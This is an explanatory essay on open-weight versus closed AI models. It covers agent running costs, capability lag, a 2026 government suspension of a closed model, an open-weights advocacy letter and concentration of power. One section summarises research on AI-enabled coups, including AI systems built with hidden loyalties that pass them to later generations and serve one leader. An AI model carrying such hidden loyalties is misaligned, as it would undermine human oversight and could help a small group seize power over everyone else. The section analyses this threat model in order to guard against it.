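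A small, fully open model has every kind of openness and offers nearly every kind of access, but it may not be able to do what the user needs. Someone with a long and complicated insurance claim may be better off with a closed model, even though they can't inspect it. A researcher who wants to know where a model's errors come from would choose a fully open one.

### Which premises need which kind of openness

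The premise that agents give their users real power and benefit depends only on agents being affordable and usable. A closed assistant that files invoices correctly saves a shopkeeper as much time as an open one.

Low prices still leave a few providers in control of access. Open framework code helps by making it easier to switch providers, but if every provider refuses a user, that user needs a model with open weights.

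The premise that openness makes access cheaper and harder to withdraw combines two claims with different requirements. Cheap access doesn't strictly depend on open weights, because closed services can also compete on price, and open weights bring competition only if their licence allows commercial hosting. An agent is hard to withdraw only if users have both its code and its weights, under a licence the developer can't revoke.

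Outsiders can improve an agent framework if they have its code. With a model's weights, they can test it closely and fine-tune it, but they may also need the training code and data to trace a fault to its origin. People who defend open-weight models by pointing to the success of open-source software are therefore claiming some benefits that only fully open models can provide.

The last premise, about harm, matters most for open weights. Publishing a framework adds fairly little to what a competent programmer could build, since mini-SWE-agent is only about a hundred lines of code. A cheap closed service may attract abusers, but its provider can still cut them off, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

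## What it costs to run a capable agent

Running an agent costs money even when the framework and weights are free, because computers have to run the model on every pass through the agent's loop. One assumption behind the case for wide access is that openness lowers this cost. It often does, but by less than one would expect from the advertised prices, and some of the cheapest models are closed.

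### Why long tasks use so many tokens

As in the invoice example, the framework resends the whole history on every pass. Suppose the starting prompt has *S* tokens and each step adds *d* more, for the model's tool call and the result that comes back. The first step sends *S* tokens, the next *S* + *d*, the one after that *S* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *k* steps, the total input is:

*kS* + *d* · *k*(*k* − 1)/2

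With a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens, growth of 2,000 per step and 50 steps, the total input is 500,000 + 2,450,000, or 2.95 million tokens. These assumptions are modest, since Anthropic's *Pricing* lists about 6,600 tokens for the descriptions of a set of browser tools and about 2,500 for an average web page. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, it produces 25,000 tokens of output. The complete record of the job is only about 110,000 tokens, but the framework has sent most of it many times.

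The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. A job of 100 steps needs 10.9 million input tokens, nearly four times as many as a job of 50. Splitting the 50-step job among five sub-agents that take ten steps each, with the same starting prompt, therefore cuts the total to 950,000 tokens, less than a third of what one agent needs. But a sub-agent sorting invoices has no access to what another found in the mailbox unless the main agent passes it on.

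### The price of one task

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest closed models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those rates the 50-step task costs $24.60, made up of $23.60 for input and $1.00 for output. The same task costs $6.15 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, based on the prices Willison reported in October in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), which were $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot at first offered K3.1 Pro only through its own service, but it had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

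On these figures, the open model costs a quarter as much. But a well-designed framework lowers both costs through prompt caching, a discount on text the provider has recently processed and stored. Of the 2.95 million input tokens, 2.84 million are repeats and only 108,000 are new.

Anthropic charges a quarter more than the normal input price to store new text for five minutes. For Fable 5.2, reading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. With caching, the task costs $2.65: $1.08 for new text, $0.57 for repeated text and $1.00 for output. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists the same $0.20 for stored text and no surcharge for storing it, which brings the task to $1.03. Caching reduces the open model's price advantage from 4 times to about 2.6 times.

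The table applies the same calculation to other models, with prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* for GPT-6.2.

| Model | Type | Input / output, per million tokens | Stored text, per million tokens | Task without caching | Task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8 / $40 | $0.40 | $24.60 | $3.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 / $40 | $0.20 | $24.60 | $2.65 |
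| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 / $20 | $0.20 | $12.30 | $1.61 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $2 / $10 | $0.20 | $6.15 | $1.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | $6.15 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.31 | $0.05 |

GPT-6.2 Sol has the same basic price as Kimi and is cheaper with caching. OpenAI charges a twentieth of Kimi's basic price for GPT-6 Luna, which would do the task for about five cents if it is capable of it.

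With caching, more than half of Kimi's bill is for reading stored text. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer of open-weight models, likewise says that these charges often make up a large share of agents' costs. The discount also depends on how soon the next request arrives. If the user of Fable 5.2 takes ten minutes to approve the last step, the five-minute store expires and all 108,000 tokens are billed again without the discount, which adds about a dollar to a $2.65 task.

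Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs each one through a set of tasks called the Intelligence Index. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model produced 150 million tokens on these tasks, against a median of 87 million, and cost $2.11 per task. GPT-6 Astra, an older closed model, costs five times as much per token, but Artificial Analysis put its cost per task at $0.82 on its lowest setting and up to about four times that on others. Astra therefore cost less than half as much per task as Kimi on its lowest setting and roughly one and a half times as much on its most expensive. Astra is also less capable on its lowest setting.

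When a cheap model fails, the user has to run the task again. If the user can recognise a failure at once, the expected cost of completing the task is the price of one attempt divided by the chance of success. Kimi, at $1.03 an attempt, is then cheaper than Fable 5.2, at $2.65, as long as it succeeds at least 39% as often. But checking takes time. At $20 an hour, ten minutes spent looking for a misfiled invoice cost $3.33, more than an attempt with either model. For work that is hard to check, the more reliable model may be cheaper overall.

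### Competition and DeepSeek's price rise

The cost of a given level of ability has fallen fast. By Mozilla's estimate, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 dropped about sixtyfold in 45 months. Competition between hosts of open models probably contributed. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* points out that OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026, one day before DeepSeek released a new version of its V4-Flash. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition, although several companies were also making their models more efficient that month. If the cut was a response to DeepSeek, an open model helped lower prices even for people who don't use open models.

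Two weeks later DeepSeek raised its own prices. The price of output from V4-Flash rose from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak times and $0.66 off-peak. For the larger V4-Pro, it rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 off-peak. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The peak hours listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* match the working day in China, so users in Europe or America could often pay the lower rate, and scheduled jobs can run off-peak. Mozilla called this the first rise in the list price of an open model.

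In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at lower prices and announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro. From 14 September it sent all V4-Pro requests to the new model, which it described as better and cheaper. Within about a month, customers had seen both a steep price rise and the withdrawal of a model, the two things advocates of openness warn can happen with closed providers.

The difference is that others could keep running V4-Pro. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* offers the model at DeepSeek's peak price for new input and output. It charges three times as much for stored text, though, so the 50-step task costs about $0.61, compared with $0.37 at DeepSeek's peak rates. Open weights protected customers from losing the model but didn't bring back the old price. Doubleword halves the price for users who can wait up to 24 hours for each answer, but that is little use to an agent, which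 needs each answer before it can take the next step.

A host's prices have to cover its chips and electricity, whatever the model's licence. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it presented Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that publishing the weights lets a company in this position draw on other companies' computing power. This also helps customers if those companies have spare chips.

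### Running a model on owned hardware

A model's weights have to fit in the computer's memory. Their size in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters, in billions, times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek calls the smallest model in its new family, has 552 billion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up about 276 gigabytes, more than eight times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. The model uses only 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which reduces the computation, but all 552 billion must still be available because different tokens use different parameters.

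Smaller models can run on home computers. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that could run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best one for a single server scored 10 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that run on consumer graphics cards match what the leading models could do a year or less earlier.

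A rough calculation shows when buying a computer for this pays off. Suppose the computer costs $3,000, lasts three years, draws 500 watts and takes ten minutes to complete the 50-step task. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs less than two cents per task. The computer costs $2.74 a day whether or not it is used. An owner who runs one task a day pays $2.76 per task, more than Fable 5.2 costs with caching, and gets a much weaker model. At ten tasks a day, the cost falls to 29 cents per task. To match GPT-6 Luna's five cents, the computer would need to run more than 70 tasks a day, or about 12 hours of continuous use.

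People who already own a suitable computer pay only for electricity to run a local model. They also keep their files on that computer, and no company can cut off their access. Those two benefits may be better reasons to run one than saving money.

Only heavy users can justify buying hardware for the largest models. If a server big enough for Kimi K3's weights costs $400,000 and lasts four years, it costs $274 a day before electricity and staff. That would buy about 265 of the 50-step tasks from K3.1 Pro's API. A large company or a university might run that many tasks a day, but a shop won't.

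### How far open models trail closed ones

A low price is worth less if the cheaper model can't do the work. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier performance. Recent estimates agree on a gap of roughly four months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if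 it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted trends to the open and closed models and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours, so a comparable open model would manage about seven.

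Mozilla reads too much into the figures when it concludes that open and closed models can both do jobs of under eight hours and that neither can do jobs of more than twelve. A 12-hour limit means that the model fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and it also fails some much shorter ones. In Mozilla's fit, open models are improving faster, with their limit doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch found that the average lag, which was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, has since grown to four.

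Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report gives a wider range of two to five months. All these figures depend on the choice of benchmarks, and Epoch thinks its own estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Closed laboratories also withhold some of their best models from release. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust than open ones with the same scores, especially for people who keep giving them new kinds of work.

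One bias can instead make open models' lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a given score may have had some luck. If testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get the lucky early result.

The lag also varies with the kind of work. In October, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, they were about seven months behind. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led all other models in building web pages. On professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

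Very long prompts are another weakness, which matters for agents. When testers hid several facts in a million-token prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41%. The 50-step task stays far below that length, but an agent that works for days may not.

### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

Mozilla's September edition compares the best open model, Kimi K3, with two closed models on price and Intelligence Index score. Kimi lists K3 at $3 for input and $15 for output. It scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. NeuronFeed reported in its summary of Mozilla's findings that this leader was Claude Opus 5, which cost $5 for input and $25 for output. Kimi K3 scored two points below the other closed model, Fable 5, at 30% of the price. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5 but scored one point lower.

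Both comparisons are now out of date. At its release in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a newer version of the index, three points behind Opus 5.5, at half the price. Kimi K3's earlier score of 57 came from an older, easier version of the index. Willison wrote that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the frontier before. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which completed 41.3% of the work on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5. A published gap of three points can therefore become misleading within a month.

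### What people use

OpenRouter gives programmers access to many models through one API and publishes figures on which ones they choose. Open models handled about a third of its tokens in late 2025 and the majority by the summer of 2026, according to NeuronFeed. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten that handled the most tokens in August. DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had led in number of requests for 51 weeks.

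These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they miss people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and anyone who runs a model at home. Programmers who use a service like this can change models in minutes, so they probably care more about price than most customers do. Counting tokens also favours models that write a lot, like Kimi K3.1 Pro. The figures are good evidence that price-conscious programmers have moved to open models, but they don't measure what share of all AI use is open.

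Downloads are an even poorer guide. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to baeke.info's (2026) summary of the site's report. Nearly all the open models that come close to the best closed models have more than 100 billion parameters.

In Mozilla's survey with SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, which means many developers treat them as tools for different jobs. Open models reached production less often than closed ones. The most common obstacle, named by 27% of 1,411 developers, was the cost of infrastructure or computing, followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough.

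Cost may be the most common complaint without being the main reason developers stop using open models. Mozilla found that developers who had stopped complained about cost about as much as those who still used the models, but were more likely to mention operational problems. The obstacles also vary by region. In South Asia, 39% named security, privacy or compliance and 28% named cost, while in Western Europe maintenance and deployment were each named slightly more often than cost.

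### Who gains from free weights

Companies with technical staff and a steady load of work gain the most from open models. They can keep their own servers busy or move between hosts, and they can keep using a model that suits them after its developer discontinues it. Hosting companies can sell a model they didn't pay to train. Individual programmers get a cheap model close to the frontier, although GPT-6.2 Sol is now similarly priced. Customers of closed services also gain if competition from open models pushes prices down.

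Free weights change little directly for a person with no technical skills. They still need a host or an app, and they can choose between open and closed models on price and quality. Running the 50-step task once a day on Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $31 a month. Kimi's cheapest paid plan costs $19 when billed monthly, but plans like this limit use. A shop in a rich country could reasonably pay either amount as a business expense, but someone who lives on a few dollars a day could afford neither. That person is more likely to use a free chatbot or a very cheap closed model such as GPT-6 Luna, if the provider serves their country and accepts a form of payment they have.

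Free weights can still reach people no commercial service would, when the job is narrow enough for a small model. In the introduction to its report, Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model fits on the phone. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Neither is a general agent that can work through 50 steps. To use one, the farmers would need a connection and someone to pay for the computing.

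## Keeping control of AI out of few hands

The case against leaving control of AI to a few companies has three premises: providers of closed models have real power over their users, capable AI increases that power, and giving users their own copies of a model limits it.

### What a provider controls

A company that provides an AI model can raise its price, withdraw it or restrict its use. DeepSeek raised its prices steeply in August 2026 and began phasing out a model a month later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Providers can also monitor their customers. Anthropic keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to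 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An agent exposes more data to the model's provider than a chatbot does, because the agent's framework sends the model the emails and files the agent has read.

Providers can use these powers well. Stored data helps them catch abusers, and many people would approve of the refusal to the Pentagon. But a customer who disagrees with a rule can only leave, which is little help if the other providers have the same rule.

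The second premise is that capable agents make users more dependent on AI providers. If agents handle a shop's orders and accounts, losing them would be more like losing staff than losing a convenience such as a chatbot. Providers could also gain influence over what people believe. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* raises the possibility that AI advisers will subtly favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked the effects of training. But agents can also reduce dependence if they keep their skills and memory in an open framework, because users can then change models without starting again.

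The third premise is that a copy gives its holder an alternative. A closed provider can charge at most the open model's price for a task plus what the closed model's better work is worth to the customer. Above that, the customer would switch. The 50-step task priced earlier costs $1.03 with one of Moonshot's open models. If a shopkeeper would pay $3 more for a closed model's reliability, its provider could charge at most $4.03. This limit also protects people who never use the open model, but it rises as the gap in quality widens.

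Having their own copy of a model's weights also protects users if the model is withdrawn. Noqta (2026) summarises an essay by the security researcher Niels Provos, who argued that users of open weights can stay on an exact version and that no political order can revoke it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that open weights counter market concentration and let more people take part in governing AI. But it treats these benefits as reasons to consider a release, and developers must still weigh them against the risks the release adds.

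### Markets, politics and military force

"Concentration of power" can mean several things, and open models affect them differently. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes five forms of power, including economic power, institutional authority, and physical force.

A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A market with one firm scores 10,000, one with three equal firms scores 3,333, and one with ten equal firms scores 1,000. AI has several markets, including those for models, hosting and chips, and one can become more competitive while another stays concentrated.

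Political power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind everyone else and nobody can overrule or remove them. Stead and Hobbs define the extreme form in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily language models help users shift power, summarises their definition in three parts: a group acquires power, others lose theirs, and the new arrangement becomes entrenched. A company with a large market share doesn't meet this definition if courts, voters and rivals can still constrain it.

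Military power is concentrated when one person or a small group commands enough force that no other part of the state can stop them. This can happen in a country with a competitive economy, and a country with a monopoly in AI can still have an army that obeys the law.

One form of concentration can lead to another. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, points out that governments now have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because happy and healthy people work more productively and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue. The world is far from this point. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP and no country earns more than a quarter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one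 must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic disabled both for all customers that day to make sure it complied, and kept its other models available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

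The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported the government's right to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence.

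The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

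The episode is strong evidence that access to a closed model can disappear overnight. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people were using the model it had to recall. The episode is weaker evidence about the power of companies, since Anthropic opposed the order and lost business by obeying it. The state could cut off all those users because a single company controlled their access to the model. The harm was limited because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a rival.

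If Fable's weights had been public, the order would have had little effect on copies abroad. The government also could have done little about those copies if the flaw had turned out to be serious. People who use an open model through an American host would still have depended on what the government allowed that host to do.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July, six weeks after the order, Microsoft, Nvidia and 23 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet, and argues that the United States faces a similar choice over AI. It says that one leading model is not enough and calls for the country to build an open system that reaches every part of the economy.

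They make four claims for open weights:

- *Access.* Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They can use small, specialised models for routine work and keep the most powerful ones for problems that need them.
- *Competition.* When many organisations can adapt and run advanced models, developers face more rivals, and so do sellers of chips, cloud computing, applications and services. The signatories expect this to lower costs and keep the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands".
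- *Customer control.* Organisations can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and run it where they like. They are less likely to get locked into one provider or lose the abilities they have built up.
- *Single points of failure.* Attackers can breach closed models, and those models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If the world relies on a few of them, one failure affects a large part of it.

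The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a ban, partly because they think defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask it to treat distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique and to address unlawful copying with narrower rules.

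The claims about access and customer control are the best supported. Anthropic, which declined to sign, accepts both and agrees that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The claim about single points of failure is only partly right. When a host goes down, its customers can run the same open model on another host. But if thousands of businesses run Kimi K3, they all share any hidden flaw in it. Using different models, whether open or closed, protects against that kind of failure.

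The number of signatories grew quickly, so reports give different totals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) counted 25 on the first day. PPC Land (2026) gave 77 in its article on Anthropic's reply of 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August. None of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that hadn't, according to Axios. The later list also includes Amazon, SpaceX, OpenClaw and Nous Research. Anthropic didn't sign because it disputed the claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access favours defenders.

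### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Tom's Hardware explains that companies and regional cloud providers often run open models on their own servers. Unlike Google and Amazon, these buyers don't design their own chips, so they are natural customers for Nvidia. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, which makes other customers more valuable to Nvidia. Replit, a coding company that signed, builds its service on other developers' models. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

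Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest, since free alternatives limit what they can charge. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the restrictions would lock in the two companies' position. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models.

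OpenAI's position is less clear. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 23 July that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open models. OpenAI signed the letter within days. Forlini suggests that the company may have feared government control over which models companies can sell, after having to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6.

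This helps explain what the letter leaves out, though it doesn't make the arguments on either side false. The signatories object to a few companies controlling the best models and ask for more access to computing power, but they propose no limits on the few companies that sell it, several of which signed.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The letter is mostly about markets. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the more extreme danger that a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, which they described in April 2025 as far beyond existing systems.

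The argument starts from the fact that rulers need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and either can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build systems with hidden loyalties and have each generation pass them on to the next, until some of these systems ended up in the army. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

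To show how large such an advantage could be, they estimate how many AI workers one company could run in 2030. The company might have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of capacity. Together they would perform about 10²³ operations per second, compared with estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the human brain. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers. The range is very wide and the efficiency assumption is a large one, but even a million workers is far more than any laboratory employs.

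Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to narrow. The cost of developing a frontier model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer organisations could afford to build one. Governments might also merge projects for security. Within a company, executives could keep the strongest models from staff once AI did the research. Other trends favour wider access. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was falling about threefold a year, so other developers could often match a frontier model one to two years later. More organisations were also training models close to the frontier.

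They recommend sharing access, but vary it by type of ability.

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | The public in most cases; otherwise several independent groups, including all political parties |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
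| Weapons and military operations | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger of a coup is greatest when only one group has an ability, while the danger from terrorists and hostile states grows as more people get it. They would let the public have most abilities, because the danger from terrorists and hostile states is negligible for those. For the rest, they want several trusted groups to share access so that the groups can check one another. A developer can give trusted groups access without publishing a model's weights, and it can't restrict access to those groups once the weights are public.

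Open weights would help most against exclusive access, by giving outsiders capable AI of their own. They would do little about an army whose machines obey one person. Public weights might help auditors search for hidden loyalties, but Davidson and colleagues note that auditors may need the training data too. An army is unlikely to publish the weights or training data of its systems. Rules about whom military AI obeys, and contracts with several suppliers, address both dangers more directly.

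The argument depends on a series of possibilities, and nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup. 80,000 Hours shares the concern, but its profile gives reasons why power might stay distributed: AI may not become capable enough, automated research may speed up progress only a little, and existing institutions may adapt. 80,000 Hours also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could prevent a takeover by executives but make one by officials easier. The June order illustrates this trade-off, because the authority to recall a dangerous model also let officials decide who could use the best models.

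### Three test cases

*Free access that the provider can revoke.* Wide access to AI and distributed control of it are separate goals, and a single provider can achieve only the first. If one company gave everyone its best model for free, the benefits would be widespread, but the company would have the whole market and could change the model's answers for everyone at once. People could use the model to scrutinise those in power only until the company, or a government giving it orders, cut them off. Someone attempting a coup would have a strong reason to cut off access first. Several free services under different governments would be much safer than one.

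If anyone were allowed to run an open-weight model but only three data centres had the hardware to do so, the developer could no longer withdraw the model or dictate its price. But the three owners could raise prices together, and if all three data centres were in one country, its government could order them to stop running the model. The open weights would still have some value, because a fourth company could enter the market as soon as it had enough chips. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States for a similar reason. Today's open models can be run much more widely. Thousands of companies and universities could afford a server that can hold Kimi K3, at the $400,000 assumed earlier.

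If everyone has a good model and a few have a far better one, how much the gap matters depends on the task. A shopkeeper whose model files invoices correctly loses nothing if a bank has a better one. In a contest, such as a lawsuit, a cyberattack or an election campaign, the side with the better model may win, however good the other side's model is. Even when both sides have the same model, the side with more chips has an advantage because it can run more copies for longer.

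The third case is the closest to the present. In early 2026, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put the best open models about 15% behind closed ones in performance, and recent estimates put them roughly four months behind. At the current pace of progress, a four-month lead probably isn't enough for anyone to dominate a country, but it could be if progress accelerated. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in four months. A four-month lead would then be like the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

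*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about economic growth. If one group follows another along the same exponential path at a fixed delay, the ratio between them stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. For example, suppose ability grows in proportion to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present and *T* is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. A leader four months ahead has 1 + 4/(*T* − *t*) times the follower's ability, with time in months. That is about 1.2 times when *T* is two years away, twice when it is four months away and five times when it is one month away. Real growth would hit some limit before *T*, but the gap in power can still widen while the delay stays the same.

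How well open models protect against concentrated power depends on how closely they follow the frontier. If they fell far behind, sharing the strongest models with several independent bodies would matter more than publishing weaker ones.

### Chips, Chinese developers and repression

One objection is that open weights only move power from model developers to the owners of chips and data centres. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that limited access to computing power concentrates influence even when code and models are open. One of the 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed ways established companies could put pressure on new laboratories, including exclusive supply deals, product bundling and control over computing power.

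The objection is right about training, which needs more chips than all but a few can buy. It is weaker for running a finished model, because hosts of the same weights compete for customers. Nvidia's position is stronger than any host's, but a chipmaker has less day-to-day control over users than the provider of a closed model. The chipmaker doesn't normally see users' prompts, and the chips it has sold keep working if it stops selling more. A government can still cut off future supplies, which would matter a great deal over several years.

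Another objection is that most of the leading open models come from China, so relying on them replaces dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. Developers also build values into a model, as Kimi's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protest suggests. But the user's language can influence a model's answers as well as its country of origin. *PowerBench* cites research in which eight models, some of them American, became more favourable to authoritarian figures when users wrote in Mandarin.

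Advocates can reply that depending on a downloaded model is different, because Moonshot can't switch off Kimi K3 in Ohio and users can test and retrain the weights. But that applies only to models that already exist. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, by choice or on government orders, users would be left with one that fell further behind each month. American alternatives exist but have been weaker. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on the Intelligence Index against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Distributed control therefore requires capable open models from several countries, and American start-ups don't yet seem to have them. When officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, one founder told Semafor that hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

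The most serious objection is that governments can use open models too. A police force that wants to search millions of private messages for signs of dissent can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody outside the force can see. Protesters can use the same model, but they don't have the messages or the power to make arrests, so equal access can strengthen whoever already has both.

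Anthropic's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI, and it considers open weights irrelevant to that danger. China, for example, could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. This is a good argument about states with leading laboratories, but many governments have none. Open-weight models may give those governments a means of surveillance that a closed provider would refuse to supply.

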